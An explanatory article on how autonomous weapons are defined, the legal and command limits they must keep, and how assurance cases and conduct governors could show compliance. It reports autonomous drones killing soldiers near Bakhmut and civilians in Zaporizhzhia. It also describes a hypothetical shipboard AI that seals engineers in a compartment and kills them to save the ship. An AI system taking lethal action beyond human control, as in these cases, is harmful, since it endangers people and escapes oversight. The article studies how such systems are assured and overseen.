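# Conduct assurance and conduct governors for autonomous weapons

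## What limits must an autonomous weapon keep?

An autonomous weapon is one that can select and engage targets without further human action once activated. A person decides to launch it and sets the terms on which it operates, but nobody picks the particular vehicle, radar or missile it strikes. The weapon's conduct is what it engages, where, when and with what expected harm. Its limits are the legal, command and technical restrictions on that conduct for a given mission.

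Conduct assurance means building justified confidence that a weapon's conduct stays within its limits. It usually takes the form of an assurance case, a structured argument that a stated claim about a system holds, with evidence for each step. A conduct governor is a separate part of the weapon that checks each proposed action against the limits and can permit, block or replace it. Neither term is standard, and engineers have published related designs under names such as "ethical governor" and "runtime assurance". Work on either can start only after someone has stated the limits.

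### Which weapons count as autonomous

The US Department of Defense defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". A weapon that a human supervisor can override still counts if it can select and engage targets without further input. *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Lundgren and Wood, 2026) calls this the standard view because many states, campaign groups and scholars hold some version of it.

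A United Nations expert group settled on similar wording. The group works under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons with excessively injurious or indiscriminate effects. Its chair, Robert in den Bosch, told a preparatory meeting for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* that the group had adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. The report, as Lundgren and Wood quote it, describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target", and of doing so "in a way that results in loss of life", without intervention by a human operator.

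The reference to loss of life came late. The main sentence of the group's earlier draft, the *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025), did not mention it. In the last week of talks, according to the transcript of the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), South Korea asked for the words "with lethal force". Panama objected that "lethal" has no basis in the law of armed conflict, which also protects civilians from injury and protects their property. Under the compromise, the test is what a system can do, not what it was designed to do. The chair put this on record before the group adopted the paragraph, according to a United Nations transcript of the session. A weapon that can kill therefore falls within the definition even if its users only destroy equipment with it.

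States also argued over "fire-and-forget" munitions, which an operator aims at a chosen target and which then home in on it on their own. The final text excludes from the definition weapons that engage a specific target, or a specific group of targets, that people have determined. The chair gave the example of a particular formation that the attackers have identified. The chair's recorded understanding is that a weapon remains inside the definition if the attackers name only a class of target and the system determines which members to engage.

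These definitions are broad. The Phalanx is a radar-guided gun that the US Navy has carried on its ships for decades to shoot down incoming missiles. The encyclopedia entry *Warfare* (2026) classes it as a weapon that selects and engages targets by itself, because a human monitors and reacts so much more slowly than the machine. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of armed conflict, also counts close-in guns, or at least some of their modes, as autonomous weapons, and it includes mines too.

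The Molniya is a cheap Russian attack drone, and some recent examples carry a small commercial computer in place of a radio link. According to *NYT* (2026), the independent Russian news outlet Meduza's summary of a New York Times investigation, Ukrainian experts believe that an operator programs such a drone to fly to a place such as a petrol station, and that on the approach the drone picks out a kind of object its developers trained it to recognise, such as a propane tank. On the UN chair's reading, this is an autonomous weapon because the drone selects the particular tank from a class the operator chose. A drone that locks on to an object its pilot has already picked would fall outside the ICRC's definition.

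Lundgren and Wood think that both official definitions are too broad to be useful in debate. The US wording covers decades-old weapons, including landmines and missiles that home in on radar. The UN wording covers many systems built to destroy equipment, because these can also kill people, for example with falling debris from an intercepted missile. This breadth is less of a problem for the study of conduct, because weapons that fit the same definition can still need very different limits, as do a naval gun firing at missiles over open water and a drone looking for tanks in a city.

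### What the law and the commander require

Three rules of international humanitarian law, the body of law that governs how parties fight, bear most directly on conduct.

Distinction requires attackers to attack only combatants and military objectives, never civilians, civilian objects or fighters who are wounded or surrendering. A target's status can change before the strike arrives. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then returns to purely civilian use.

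Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker anticipates. A lone supply lorry parked against the wall of a crowded clinic is a lawful target, but dropping a large bomb on it would very probably break this rule. The rule depends on what the attacker could reasonably expect beforehand, so the number of people killed does not by itself show whether the attack broke it.

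Precautions are the steps attackers must take to spare civilians: verifying the target as far as feasible, choosing means and timing that reduce harm, and calling off an attack once it becomes apparent that the target is not lawful or that the harm would be excessive. For example, a crew about to bomb a bridge must break off if it sees a column of refugees start to cross.

All three rules depend on facts that change, which is a problem for an autonomous weapon because it strikes whatever matches a target profile. The profile is a generalised description, such as a shape, a radar signature or a speed, and a bus full of soldiers may match the same one as a bus full of commuters. The ICRC concludes that a user may set such a weapon only against targets whose legal status will probably stay the same between activation and strike. Missiles, tanks and warships meet this test because they are military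 objectives by nature. A bus, a bridge or a petrol station becomes a military objective only through its location, purpose or use, and can stop being one within minutes. The legal status of people is even harder to predict, because a soldier can surrender or be wounded at any moment. The ICRC therefore wants a treaty to confine autonomous weapons to objectives that are military by nature and to ban their use against people.

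States have not accepted the ICRC's position. Earlier drafts from the UN group included the restriction to objectives that are military by nature, but the ICRC complained that it was gone by July 2026. Russia told the preparatory meeting for the United Nations conference that it saw no convincing argument for any additional restrictions, and in November the conference agreed only to "elaborate" an instrument, not to negotiate a treaty, as Løvold (2026) reported in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*.

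Lawyers also disagree about when an attack by an autonomous weapon starts, as the ICRC acknowledges. The ICRC argues that each engagement is an attack that begins when a human activates the weapon, because only humans can make the legal assessment and no human takes part after activation. On this view, the commander must judge in advance every strike the weapon could make, across the whole area and period in which it is active, allowing for reasonably foreseeable changes. If the attack started only when an object triggered the weapon, the law would require a judgement when no human was there to make it, unless software could. Whether software can apply these rules is a separate dispute.

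Rules of engagement are a commander's orders on when and how a force may use its weapons. They rank below the law and cannot authorise what it forbids, but they are often stricter, for political or tactical reasons. A government that wants to keep a neighbour out of a war may forbid strikes within ten kilometres of the border, even against lawful targets. A commander may put a power station off limits because the army will need the electricity next month. Air-defence units use a short set of fire-control orders. Under "weapons free" a crew may fire at anything it has not identified as friendly, under "weapons tight" only at what it has identified as hostile, and under "weapons hold" only in self-defence or on a direct order.

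Such orders can change overnight. A manufacturer can build some limits into a weapon permanently, but somebody has to load the rest before each mission. Anyone who claims that the weapon keeps its limits therefore has to specify which version of those limits they mean.

### Limits that a machine can hold

Neither "excessive" nor "feasible" is a setting on a weapon. Commanders and engineers work instead with technical limits, which narrow what the weapon can do until a person can judge the remaining possibilities beforehand. The common ones are these:

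- target class, the kinds of object that the weapon may engage, such as incoming missiles or armoured vehicles;
- area, usually a boundary on the map outside which the weapon may not strike;
- time window, after which the weapon must stop, return or disable itself;
- number of engagements, a cap on how many strikes one activation allows.

The ICRC would also limit the situations in which the weapon may be used, above all to those where no civilians are present, and would require that a human supervisor be able to intervene in time and switch it off.

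Suppose that 50 civilian lorries an hour pass through the area where a weapon is hunting for armoured vehicles, and that it mistakes one lorry in a thousand for a target. The expected number of wrongful engagements is 50 × 0.001, or 0.05, in an hour and 1.2 in a day. If traffic is evenly spread, halving the area halves both figures. A cap of two engagements does little to prevent the first mistake, but if the weapon has an unforeseen fault, such as always misreading a new lorry model, it can attack only two lorries rather than fifty. These limits reduce the weapon's opportunities for error and the damage errors can do, but they do not make any individual strike lawful.

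Time also makes the operator's information less reliable, an effect the arithmetic leaves out. In the United Nations debate on fire-and-forget weapons, Ireland pointed out that the operator's original assessment of the target degrades the longer a system operates and the further it ranges. An observation that a village is empty may be reliable for twenty minutes but useless by evening. A time window therefore partly limits how out of date the commander's information can become.

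Armed forces already impose limits of this sort. According to the ICRC, they use most autonomous weapons only where civilians are absent or where barriers keep them out. Many are fixed in place, and a human operator supervises almost all of them in real time. Mines are the main exception, and the harm they did led states to write treaties against them. The ICRC also sees these limits loosening as militaries invest in swarms and in loitering munitions, which circle over an area until they find a target.

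### Working, safe and within limits

The question here is whether a weapon acts within its limits. This is separate from whether it works and whether it is safe for its own side. A weapon works if it finds, hits and destroys what its users send it against often enough to be worth having. It is safe for its own side if it does not explode in the magazine, fall on the launch crew or attack friendly aircraft.

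Whether a weapon works, whether it is safe and whether it keeps its limits are separate questions, and evidence that answers one does not automatically answer another. A drone might find fuel tanks nine times in ten and never endanger its crew, yet break the law on most flights because the tanks belong to civilians. A weapon that never fires keeps every limit on the use of force but is useless. The questions do overlap, since a weapon that misses may hit something it was not allowed to hit, and a strike on friendly troops is both a safety failure and a breach of orders. A state's legal review of a new weapon comes closest to addressing the question of limits, but it focuses on whether anyone could use the weapon lawfully.

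### Bakhmut and Zaporizhzhia

Two reported attacks in Ukraine have made the question of limits practical. The earlier took place near Bakhmut, in eastern Ukraine, about two years before Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) described it in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*. Ten drones struck a field and killed at least two soldiers, probably the first people to die in an attack by fully autonomous drones. The evidence that the drones chose their own targets is a statement by Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker. He said that AI identified the targets and that, once the drones are launched into a chosen area, "we know everything will be dead" there. Kokhanovskyy is well placed to know how the drones worked, but he also has a product to sell, and Castellanos-Jankiewicz cites no independent examination of them. If his description is right, the limit that mattered was the boundary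 of the field, and compliance with the principle of distinction depended on whether the people who drew that boundary knew who was inside it.

The Zaporizhzhia attack is better documented. On 6 July 2026 a Russian Molniya drone exploded at a petrol station in the city and killed a 19-year-old student and two men aged 41 and 48. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) and Meduza draw on the New York Times investigation, which relied on Ukrainian officials and specialists who had examined wreckage.

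The evidence that nobody was steering the drones is fairly strong. Meduza reports that they had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator, and that none of the group of about six was transmitting. A drone flying to fixed coordinates would also be silent, so silence alone does not prove that a drone selected its own target. To show target selection, the investigators rely on the contents of an Nvidia minicomputer, which the Russians had left unencrypted. It held terrain images for navigation, along with code that, according to the Ukrainian experts, showed the kinds of target the drone could recognise and attack. These experts work for one side in the war. Reporters saw two other wrecks containing the same type of computer, but the New York Times article did not show the wreck of the drone that killed the three people.

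It is also doubtful that target selection was the immediate cause of the deaths. According to CNN Brasil's *Drone russo guiado por IA mata três civis em ataque na Ucrânia* (2026), the drone hit a wall and exploded before reaching its target, scattering fragments. Castellanos-Jankiewicz likewise writes that it failed to clear a building and exploded near civilians who were sheltering. On these accounts, the drone crashed while flying towards propane tanks, with no operator to correct its course or call it off, and had not selected the three victims as targets.

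That crash was a failure to work. Whether the drone was also outside its limits depends on facts the investigators have not established, including what its operators knew about the petrol station and whether the software had any check for people nearby. If the drone had cleared the building and struck a fuel tank, it would have performed as its operators intended. They would still have had to show that a petrol station in a city was a military objective that evening and that the expected harm to the people around it was not excessive.

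## Why is an ordinary weapon safety certificate not enough?

Armed forces certify weapons as safe before issuing them. The certificate covers the equipment, on the assumption that a trained person will decide when to fire it. An autonomous weapon takes over part of that decision, which neither the certificate nor anybody's training covers. This gap is clear in the Royal Navy, whose safety rules treat equipment and people separately.

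### Equipment, people and the owners of risk

The navy needs two findings before it uses a ship or a weapon. The first, "safe to operate", is about the equipment. The Defence Maritime Regulator's *DSA03* (2025), a glossary for the UK's military maritime safety rules, defines it as a declaration that a platform is safe within its operating envelope, the limits and conditions that the safety argument covers. The second, "operate safely", is an accountable officer's judgement that an activity as a whole is safe in a specific operational context, taking training, people, equipment and logistics together.

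Different organisations supply the evidence. Equipment authorities buy and maintain a weapon, and argue in a safety case that it is safe. The Naval Authority, a certifying body independent of the weapon's users, checks the weapon against standards. Training authorities train and vet the crew, and the commanding officer makes sure the crew follows its training.

*Autonomy is the answer, what was the question again?* (Spayne, Lacey and colleagues, 2024) compares this arrangement to British rules for road users. A car needs an MOT certificate, which shows that it has passed a roadworthiness test, and its driver needs a licence. The car and the driver are assessed separately. *Operating itself safely* (Spayne, Lacey and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a handgun. Certificates for its design, calibration and maintenance show that the gun is safe to operate, while training qualifies the soldier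 to make predictable judgements about when to fire.

Some risk always remains, and named duty holders are legally accountable for keeping risks to life tolerable and "as low as reasonably practicable". Risk reaches that level when reducing it further would require sacrifices, including money and military capability, that are disproportionate to the benefit. The Ministry of Defence set up the system of duty holders after the 2009 Nimrod review, an inquiry into the loss of a Royal Air Force aircraft.

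The greater the risk to life, the more senior the duty holder who must accept it. A ship's captain can accept minor risks but must refer major ones to a more senior duty holder. In an emergency the captain may break a safety rule and answer for it afterwards. Since January 2025 the maritime rules have called the senior and operating duty holders "accountable persons", a change the Defence Maritime Regulator announced in *DMR Regulatory Notice 05/2024* (2024). Each organisation must still identify who is accountable for what.

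### A machine that makes judgements

Spayne and colleagues use fires on ships to show where this division fails. An automated alarm reads its heat and smoke sensors and looks up the response in a fixed table. Heat alone produces a warning to investigate, smoke alone sounds the alarm, and both together sound the alarm and start the sprays. Two yes-or-no sensors give four combinations, and an engineer can test all four.

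The autonomous version is an AI that draws on data from the whole ship, including the crew's positions, the maintenance logs and the tactical situation. In the scenario, it calculates that the engineers in a burning compartment can neither put out the fire nor escape before the flames reach a leaking fuel valve. It seals the compartment with the engineers inside and releases a gas that removes the oxygen, which kills them but saves the ship. If any of the data had been different, the AI might have done something else. No table lists all the possible situations, so nobody can test them one by one.

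A chief engineer whom the navy had trained and examined would normally make that decision. Here a machine makes it, and neither equipment authorities nor training authorities can assess the machine properly. Equipment authorities grade software by integrity level, which measures how rigorously developers must build and check it. Spayne and colleagues argue that this grading cannot deal with unpredictable decisions by a system that has learned from data. Training authorities can teach and examine people, but they are not equipped to check the thousands or millions of examples a model learned from.

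Passing something like a driving test would not show that an autonomous weapon will behave well in new situations. An examiner can pass a learner driver after about forty minutes because a person who handles a dozen junctions sensibly will probably handle the next one too. A machine-learned model may handle the same dozen perfectly and then fail at a junction where the light is different. *Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, a booklet from the UK's defence laboratory, describes assurance as "difficult, but not impossible" and attributes the difficulty to the ability to respond to the unexpected, which is also what makes autonomy attractive.

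### "Safe to operate itself safely"

Peter Spayne, then a Royal Navy weapon engineer specialising in mine disposal, and three academics at Cranfield University proposed a way to fill the gap. They picture "safe to operate" and "operate safely" as two circles that move closer together as autonomy increases. Once software controls the decision to fire, the circles overlap, and the overlap requires a separate finding that the weapon is "safe to operate itself safely".

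This finding adds to the existing ones. The weapon's casing, fuze and conventional software still need certificates, and the people who maintain the weapon or may have to take control of it still need training. Spayne and colleagues treat autonomy as a state that an operator can turn up or down, so the extra finding matters only when the weapon is in its autonomous state.

Assessors would reach it by examining the weapon in layers, from single calculations to effects on society. The right-hand column below applies these layers to an imagined drone that hunts armoured vehicles. The drone example is not from the paper.

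| Layer | What assessors examine | For the drone |
|---|---|---|
| Computation | Individual calculations, as far as is reasonably practicable | The arithmetic that turns pixels into a score for "tank" |
| Architecture | How software and hardware fit together | Whether the camera and navigation software exchange data correctly |
| Platform | The system's boundaries, its conventional hazards and the rules for people near it | Whether it can arm itself while the launch crew is handling it |
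| System of systems | Other machines and people it may interact with, by design or by accident | Friendly drones and air-defence units |
| Operating environment | Where it will work and what live data it will use | Snow, smoke and local farm machinery |
| Data | Training data, data from third parties and the training simulator | Whether the training images include tractors as well as tanks |
| Deployment | Live monitoring and analysis of the data that comes back | A recording of each engagement |
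| Real-world impact | Social, political and economic effects | Whether farmers abandon the fields it patrols |

Assessing a weapon at several layers is useful because it can pass at one and fail at another. The drone in the Zaporizhzhia attack may have been able to recognise propane tanks well, but it would still have needed an assessment of what surrounds propane tanks in a city.

The computation layer is the weakest. Spayne and colleagues note that complex systems typically contain billions of computations, and an assessor who verified every one would still not know whether the drone mistakes tractors for tanks. They conclude that the effort should go mainly into checking training data and monitoring the system in use.

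### Six steps and a chance to stop

The assessment would span the weapon's whole life in six steps, starting before the navy buys anything. In the "prepare" step, the organisation settles its main requirements, its definitions and how it will govern the project. In "cartography", it maps the requirements across all the connected systems and the intended operating environment. A global risk assessment then covers known and predicted dangers, including whether an operator could understand the situation and take control when the machine changes state. Spayne and colleagues suggest that a generative AI model could work through the vast number of possible scenarios, though someone would then have to catch anything it missed.

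The fourth step is a go/no-go decision. The team asks whether the project is feasible at an acceptable cost, and whether the weapon, or any part of it, needs to be autonomous. If a remotely controlled weapon would do the job, the team can stop before spending heavily on data and testing. The remaining steps are monitoring and disposal. Monitoring runs through development, training and service, and feeds back into the mapping step, so the team should revisit the go/no-go decision as evidence comes in. Disposal includes a plan for emergency withdrawal.

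Spayne and colleagues expect some systems never to qualify. In 2024 they judged it "unviable at this time" to buy systems that normally operate autonomously for widespread use. They would reserve autonomy for critical situations, such as when an operator is incapacitated. The Ministry of Defence is more optimistic. In its AI policy, *JSP 936 Part 1*, it accepts that a concept might be impossible to deliver safely, responsibly and ethically, but considers it "much more likely" that developers who follow the policy will succeed.

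A weapon that gets through these steps would at first receive only interim accreditation, for a specific environment. It would receive full accreditation after extensive operational use in which it consistently did what its assessors expected. The navy could withdraw accreditation at any time.

### The research behind the proposal

Spayne and colleagues interviewed twenty people from the ministry and industry. Most of them confused automated systems with autonomous ones, although they knew equipment such as the Phalanx gun and the Seawolf missile in detail. The team partly blames the many misleading scales of autonomy, including one from the International Maritime Organization (IMO) that mostly describes types of remote control.

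That result depends on a strict definition. Spayne and colleagues reserve "autonomous" for AI whose decisions nobody can set out in a table, and they define a lethal autonomous weapon as one capable of learning. The Phalanx is autonomous under the broader US definition, and some of the "confused" interviewees may have been using that definition. The paper also gives no figure beyond "the majority".

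A buyer needs to know whether a weapon follows fixed rules or has learned from data. Engineers can assess the first kind largely by established methods, but the second needs extra assurance. A buyer who cannot tell them apart will either pay for assurance the weapon does not need or omit assurance it does need. The interviews also revealed that some developers of autonomous ships and cars had left out manual controls because they thought nobody would need them. Some of these developers had to add the controls later, and others abandoned their trials.

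The team used the interviews to refine the framework, so they are not an independent test of it. Cranfield University's *Bridging the assurance gap where human and machine certifications overlap* gives June 2026 as the project's end date and describes the framework as still in workshop testing before final publication. Cranfield University lists two journal articles by Spayne and no thesis. Defence IQ's *Peter Spayne* reports that Spayne has since left the navy and founded R2AI, a consultancy that helps organisations adopt AI. This gives Spayne a commercial interest in the idea.

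The navy's regulator has not adopted the new finding. The Defence Maritime Regulator's *DMR/RN/2025/07* (2025) lists the changes in the 2026 edition of the rules, and most of these changes concern ship registration, pollution and wrecks. The defence minister Luke Pollard told Parliament in a written answer that the regulator was working separately on options to support maritime autonomy and meant to present them by April 2026 (Pollard (2025), in *Navy*).

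### What would count as a pass?

The 2024 paper on "safe to operate itself safely" sets no thresholds comparable to those in an MOT or a driving test. A car fails its MOT if its tyres have less than 1.6 millimetres of tread, and a candidate fails the driving test for one serious fault or more than fifteen minor ones. The paper tells assessors to validate the training data but not what error rate to accept, and it requires "extensive operational use" without saying how much. Two competent assessors could therefore follow every step with the same drone and reach opposite conclusions.

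One possible standard, taken from navigation, is comparison with people. Under the Defence Maritime Regulator's *DSA03-DMR Guide to Regulation of Maritime Autonomous Systems* (2024), an autonomous vessel must meet the intent of the existing rules to a standard "at least as good as" that of a conventional crewed vessel. The guide keeps the two established findings and calls for more evidence as autonomy increases.

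The Naval Authority has used this approach to certify more than 50 boats that operate by remote control with nobody on board, according to Bain (2025), in *The UK Naval Authority Glidepath to Certified IMO Degree 4 Autonomy*. Bain, who works for the authority, describes three routes to certifying full autonomy:

- The vessel operates with no other traffic within three nautical miles, or keeps to a proven safe passing distance, and an operator can take direct control if either condition fails.
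- The vessel demonstrates that it detects objects at least as far away as a human at the helm would.
- An independent body tests in simulation how the vessel applies the international collision regulations.

Bain's account suggests that autonomy does not always need a new kind of finding, because the established ones can be extended if the authority brings in people who understand the software. But navigation is easier to assess than the use of weapons. A tester can measure detection range and passing distance in metres, while no instrument measures whether expected civilian harm is excessive. Bain does not claim that the same routes would work for weapons, and notes that the law of armed conflict limits how much autonomy is possible in the decisions that lead to firing. For a weapon, a separate finding at least requires someone to sign for the quality of the machine's judgement, which a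 hardware certificate can leave unexamined.

A safety finding would not establish whether the weapon stays within its legal and command limits. Under the duty holder system, an officer can accept a risk because removing it would reduce capability too much, and the Defence Maritime Regulator's *DMR Regulation Compliance Matrix* (2025) permits activity outside the safe operating envelope in exceptional circumstances. The ban on attacking civilians has no such exception, and no duty holder can waive it. Assessors who applied "safe to operate itself safely" to an autonomous weapon would therefore have to make those limits fixed requirements, separate from the risks that an officer may weigh.

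### Trust from repeated performance

Spayne and colleagues concede that "full safety assurances are unattainable", because nobody can predict how a system will respond to every new situation. They propose treating the machine somewhat as the navy treats people. Nobody can prove how a new officer will behave under fire, but superiors see what the officer does and extend their trust as the record grows. Repeated satisfactory performance would likewise give a basis for relying on the weapon.

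That requires a record detailed enough to judge. For each engagement, the navy would need to know what the sensors detected, how the weapon classified it and what was actually there. In war, the navy often can't find out what was there, because the wreckage may be behind enemy lines. The record must also include the occasions when the weapon held fire, because otherwise a drone that failed to attack nine tanks and hit the tenth would look flawless.

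The record also has to come from the weapon in its current form. Spayne and colleagues want operational data returned to the people who curate the training data, so that developers can optimise the system for its environment. But each retraining may change how the weapon behaves in situations it used to handle well, so good results from the old version count for less. The record also counts for less when the weapon moves to a new environment. A hundred correct engagements at sea are weak evidence of how a drone will behave in a city, where it meets objects it has never had to tell apart. Even a long, clean record often proves less statistically than people expect.

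Interim accreditation also means that part of this record comes from real operations, so people near the targets bear the risk while the navy is still learning whether it can trust the weapon. The duty holder who accepts the interim risk would therefore need to decide before the first deployment which results will lead to the weapon's withdrawal, and to have a way of recalling or disabling those already in the field. Withdrawing accreditation protects people from future harm by the weapon, but it doesn't hold anyone responsible for harm already done, whereas a soldier who fires unlawfully can face a court martial.

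## How is an assurance case for a weapon's conduct built?

Engineers begin an assurance case by writing down what the evidence has to show, because without this two competent assessors can disagree about the same weapon. They state one overall claim about the weapon and divide it into smaller claims until a test report, a proof or a record can support each one directly. *Ethical Assurance* (Burr and Leslie, 2021) defines the method as a way of giving assurance "to another party", so people who did not build the weapon must be able to follow the argument and challenge it.

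Assurance cases come from industrial safety. An explosion destroyed the Piper Alpha oil platform in 1988, and the public inquiry led the UK offshore industry to adopt safety cases, which are assurance cases about safety. US regulators now ask the makers of infusion pumps for safety cases, according to *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018), and international standards recommend them for cars and railway electronics. In a typical example that Burr and Leslie reprint, the top claim is that a control system is "acceptably safe to operate". In an assurance case for a weapon's conduct, the top claim is that the weapon stays within its limits.

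### Drawing the argument

Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) is a way to diagram the argument in an assurance case. Researchers at the University of York developed it in the early 1990s, influenced by the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's work on how people argue. The Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC) publishes the GSN standard.

*Engineering Trustworthy Self-Adaptive Software with Dynamic Assurance Cases* (Calinescu, Weyns and colleagues, 2017) gives a small example of an assurance case for the software of a heating system. The top claim is that the system is safe at all times. Three smaller claims support it, each with its own evidence: the part that controls the heating is safe (a simulation), the part that monitors it is safe (tests), and the two are independent (a formal proof). If they were not independent, one fault might disable both.

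An assurance case for a weapon needs a longer argument, as in this invented example. A warship lies at anchor off a port in wartime. Its gun can detect, select and shoot down uncrewed aircraft without anyone choosing each target, and for one night the captain permits it to do so within strict limits. It may fire only at uncrewed aircraft flying towards the ship, only on bearings between 040 and 110 degrees from true north, and only from 02:00 to 05:00. It may never fire into an air corridor that rescue helicopters use to reach the port's hospital. The corridor lies beyond the distance at which the gun engages targets, but shells that miss could reach it.

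SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) defines six principal elements.

| Element | What it contains | For the gun |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | A claim, written as a full sentence | "From 02:00 to 05:00 the gun fires only at incoming uncrewed aircraft in its sector, and never into the corridor" |
| Strategy | An explanation of how smaller claims support a larger one | Argue over each thing that has to work for the gun to keep its limits |
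| Solution | A reference to an item of evidence | The report on firing trials at the edges of the sector |
| Context | Information that fixes the meaning or scope of a claim | The captain's order and the chart of the corridor |
| Assumption | A statement that the authors deliberately leave unsupported | "Rescue helicopters stay inside the corridor" |
| Justification | A reason for including a claim or choosing a strategy | "The corridor needs its own limit because missed shells fly on" |

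Lines with solid arrowheads connect each claim to whatever supports it, and lines with hollow arrowheads connect it to its context, assumptions and justifications. The diagram must not contain loops, so engineers could not cite the gun's record of hits to show that its radar is accurate and then cite the radar's accuracy to show that the record is reliable. If they have not yet argued for a claim, they mark it with a hollow diamond.

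An assumption applies to the whole argument beneath the claim it is attached to. Attaching the assumption about helicopters to the top claim makes every part of the gun's case depend on it, so a pilot who takes a shortcut to save a dying patient puts the whole case in doubt. A reviewer with only an hour could therefore reasonably spend it on the assumptions.

SCSC warns that presenting an argument as a GSN diagram "does not establish the truth of that argument" and recommends that authors and reviewers try to disprove it.

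### Looking for reasons to doubt

A defeater is a reason to doubt some part of an assurance case. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) distinguishes three kinds by what they attack. Suppose the gun's engineers claim that it never fires outside its sector and cite trials in which it never did.

- A rebutting defeater is a reason to think that the claim is false. For example, a sailor filmed the gun firing two degrees outside the sector.
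- An undermining defeater is a reason to distrust the evidence. The instrument that recorded the gun's bearing may have been faulty.
- An undercutting defeater is a reason to think that the claim does not follow even if the evidence is sound. The trials may have taken place on a calm day, when the ship hardly rolled.

Each kind of challenge calls for a different remedy. Engineers have to fix the gun if the film is genuine, repeat the trials if the instrument was faulty, and run new trials in rough seas if the old ones were too easy. SCSC notes that reviewers often attack valid evidence when the fault is in the inference drawn from it. In a GSN diagram, a dashed arrow connects a challenge to the part it attacks, and a cross marks any part that the challenge defeats.

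According to *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), engineers can resolve a defeater by refuting it with further evidence or by openly accepting it as a residual doubt. Until they have resolved every defeater, the case is incomplete and does not support its top claim.

Accepting doubt needs particular care in a case about conduct, because no officer can waive the ban on attacking civilians. If nobody knows how well the gun's sensors work in heavy rain, the captain should not simply sign to accept that doubt. It would be better to limit the gun's operating envelope to dry weather and keep the gun off when it rains.

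### Five claims about the gun

The standard method for building a case from the top down has six steps, which Burr and Leslie summarise. The steps are to identify the claim, define the basis for stating it, choose a strategy, define the basis for the strategy, elaborate the strategy, and finally identify the evidence. SCSC also describes working upwards from existing evidence, which is useful for old equipment but makes it easier to overlook a claim that has no evidence.

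Working downwards, the gun's engineers might divide their top claim into these five:

1. The limits loaded into the gun correctly state what the law and the captain require.
2. The conduct governor blocks every shot that would break those limits.
3. The governor's information is good enough for it to recognise such a shot.
4. The crew can give the gun permission to fire and withdraw it in time.
5. The case still describes the gun as it is tonight.

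As evidence for the first claim, about the limits, an officer and a legal adviser would compare the captain's order with the gun's data file and sign the result, and the file's contents would be plotted on a chart. One possible defeater is that the order gives bearings from true north while the file holds bearings from the ship's bow. The two match when the engineers load the file, but when the tide turns and the anchored ship swings through 40 degrees, the permitted sector swings with it, perhaps across the harbour. The governor would then enforce the wrong sector, even while working as designed. Proofs about software do not normally catch this mistake, because they start from the stated requirements. Calinescu and colleagues say their method assumes the requirements are correct.

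**The governor.** Engineers could support the second claim with a proof that the governor's software never approves a forbidden shot, and with live-fire tests at the edges of each limit. *Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases for Robotic Software Models* (2026) shows how to generate this kind of evidence for robots, using methods that include Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks mathematical proofs. One defeater would be that the governor shares a processor with the controller, the part of the gun that selects targets. If a dozen drones arrive together, the controller may use so much computing time that the governor responds late. The proof would still be correct, but it would not cover the timing of the governor's decisions.

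Six British regulatory and assurance bodies, including those for nuclear power and civil aviation, took part in a workshop on autonomous inspection robots in Manchester in September 2024. *Autonomy and Safety Assurance in the Early Development of Robotics* (Abeywickrama, Wheeler and colleagues, 2025) reports that the evidence discussed there included tests to demonstrate that a robot's AI and its safety system are independent. The workshop also called for assurance cases to cover fallback modes as well as normal operation, which for the gun would mean showing what happens when the governor fails.

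The third claim, about information, is the hardest to support if the gun uses machine learning to tell drones from helicopters. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (Adler and Klaes, 2022) compares the error rates of learned models with the strictest level of a widely used engineering standard, which allows a safety function to fail between once in 10,000 and once in 100,000 times it has to act. On common classification tasks, learned models are typically wrong between once in ten and once in 1,000 times, even when their developers have taken many of the usual precautions. Even the best of these models therefore fail at least ten times too often to meet the standard alone.

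Suppose the gun's classifier mistakes one helicopter in a thousand for a drone. The engineers add a receiver that detects the identification signals helicopters transmit, and it misses one helicopter in a hundred. If the two errors are independent, both checks fail for 0.001 × 0.01 of helicopters, or one in 100,000. The evidence would be recordings of real helicopters, drones and seabirds, taken at night and in different weather.

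The defeater is that the errors may not be independent. A helicopter with an electrical fault may be both silent and unlit. If the silent helicopters are the ones that confuse the classifier, and it gets one in ten of those wrong, both checks fail for 0.01 × 0.1 of helicopters, or one in a thousand. The receiver then adds no protection, even though each check performs as its test report states.

Suppliers know some of these weaknesses better than the shipbuilder does. Adler and Klaes therefore favour modular cases, in which the maker of each component gives a guarantee that holds under stated assumptions. Their example is a component that detects workers with an infrared camera, on the assumption that their body heat is visible through whatever they are wearing. The buyer has to show that the assumption holds or restrict how people use the product. A radar maker might similarly guarantee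 that its radar locates an aircraft to within twenty metres, but only when waves are below a certain height.

**The crew.** To test the fourth claim, the engineers could time the people who will actually be on watch as they grant and withdraw permission, at night and without warning. The Manchester workshop also called for evidence that operators can intervene effectively. Suppose the drills show that an officer needs six seconds to recognise a helicopter and press the hold-fire button, but the gun fires three seconds after selecting a target. That result would defeat the claim as written. The engineers could instead claim that the crew can stop the gun before its *next* engagement, but then nobody could rely on the officer to prevent the first mistake, and the case would depend more on the claims about the governor and its information.

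The fifth claim concerns the gun in use tonight. The evidence for it would be a list of the software, settings and charts that the case covers, and a lock that prevents the gun from arming if anything differs from the list. If the list covers programs but not data, a technician could update the gun's library of drone shapes after the trials, and the gun would still arm with a classifier that nobody has tested.

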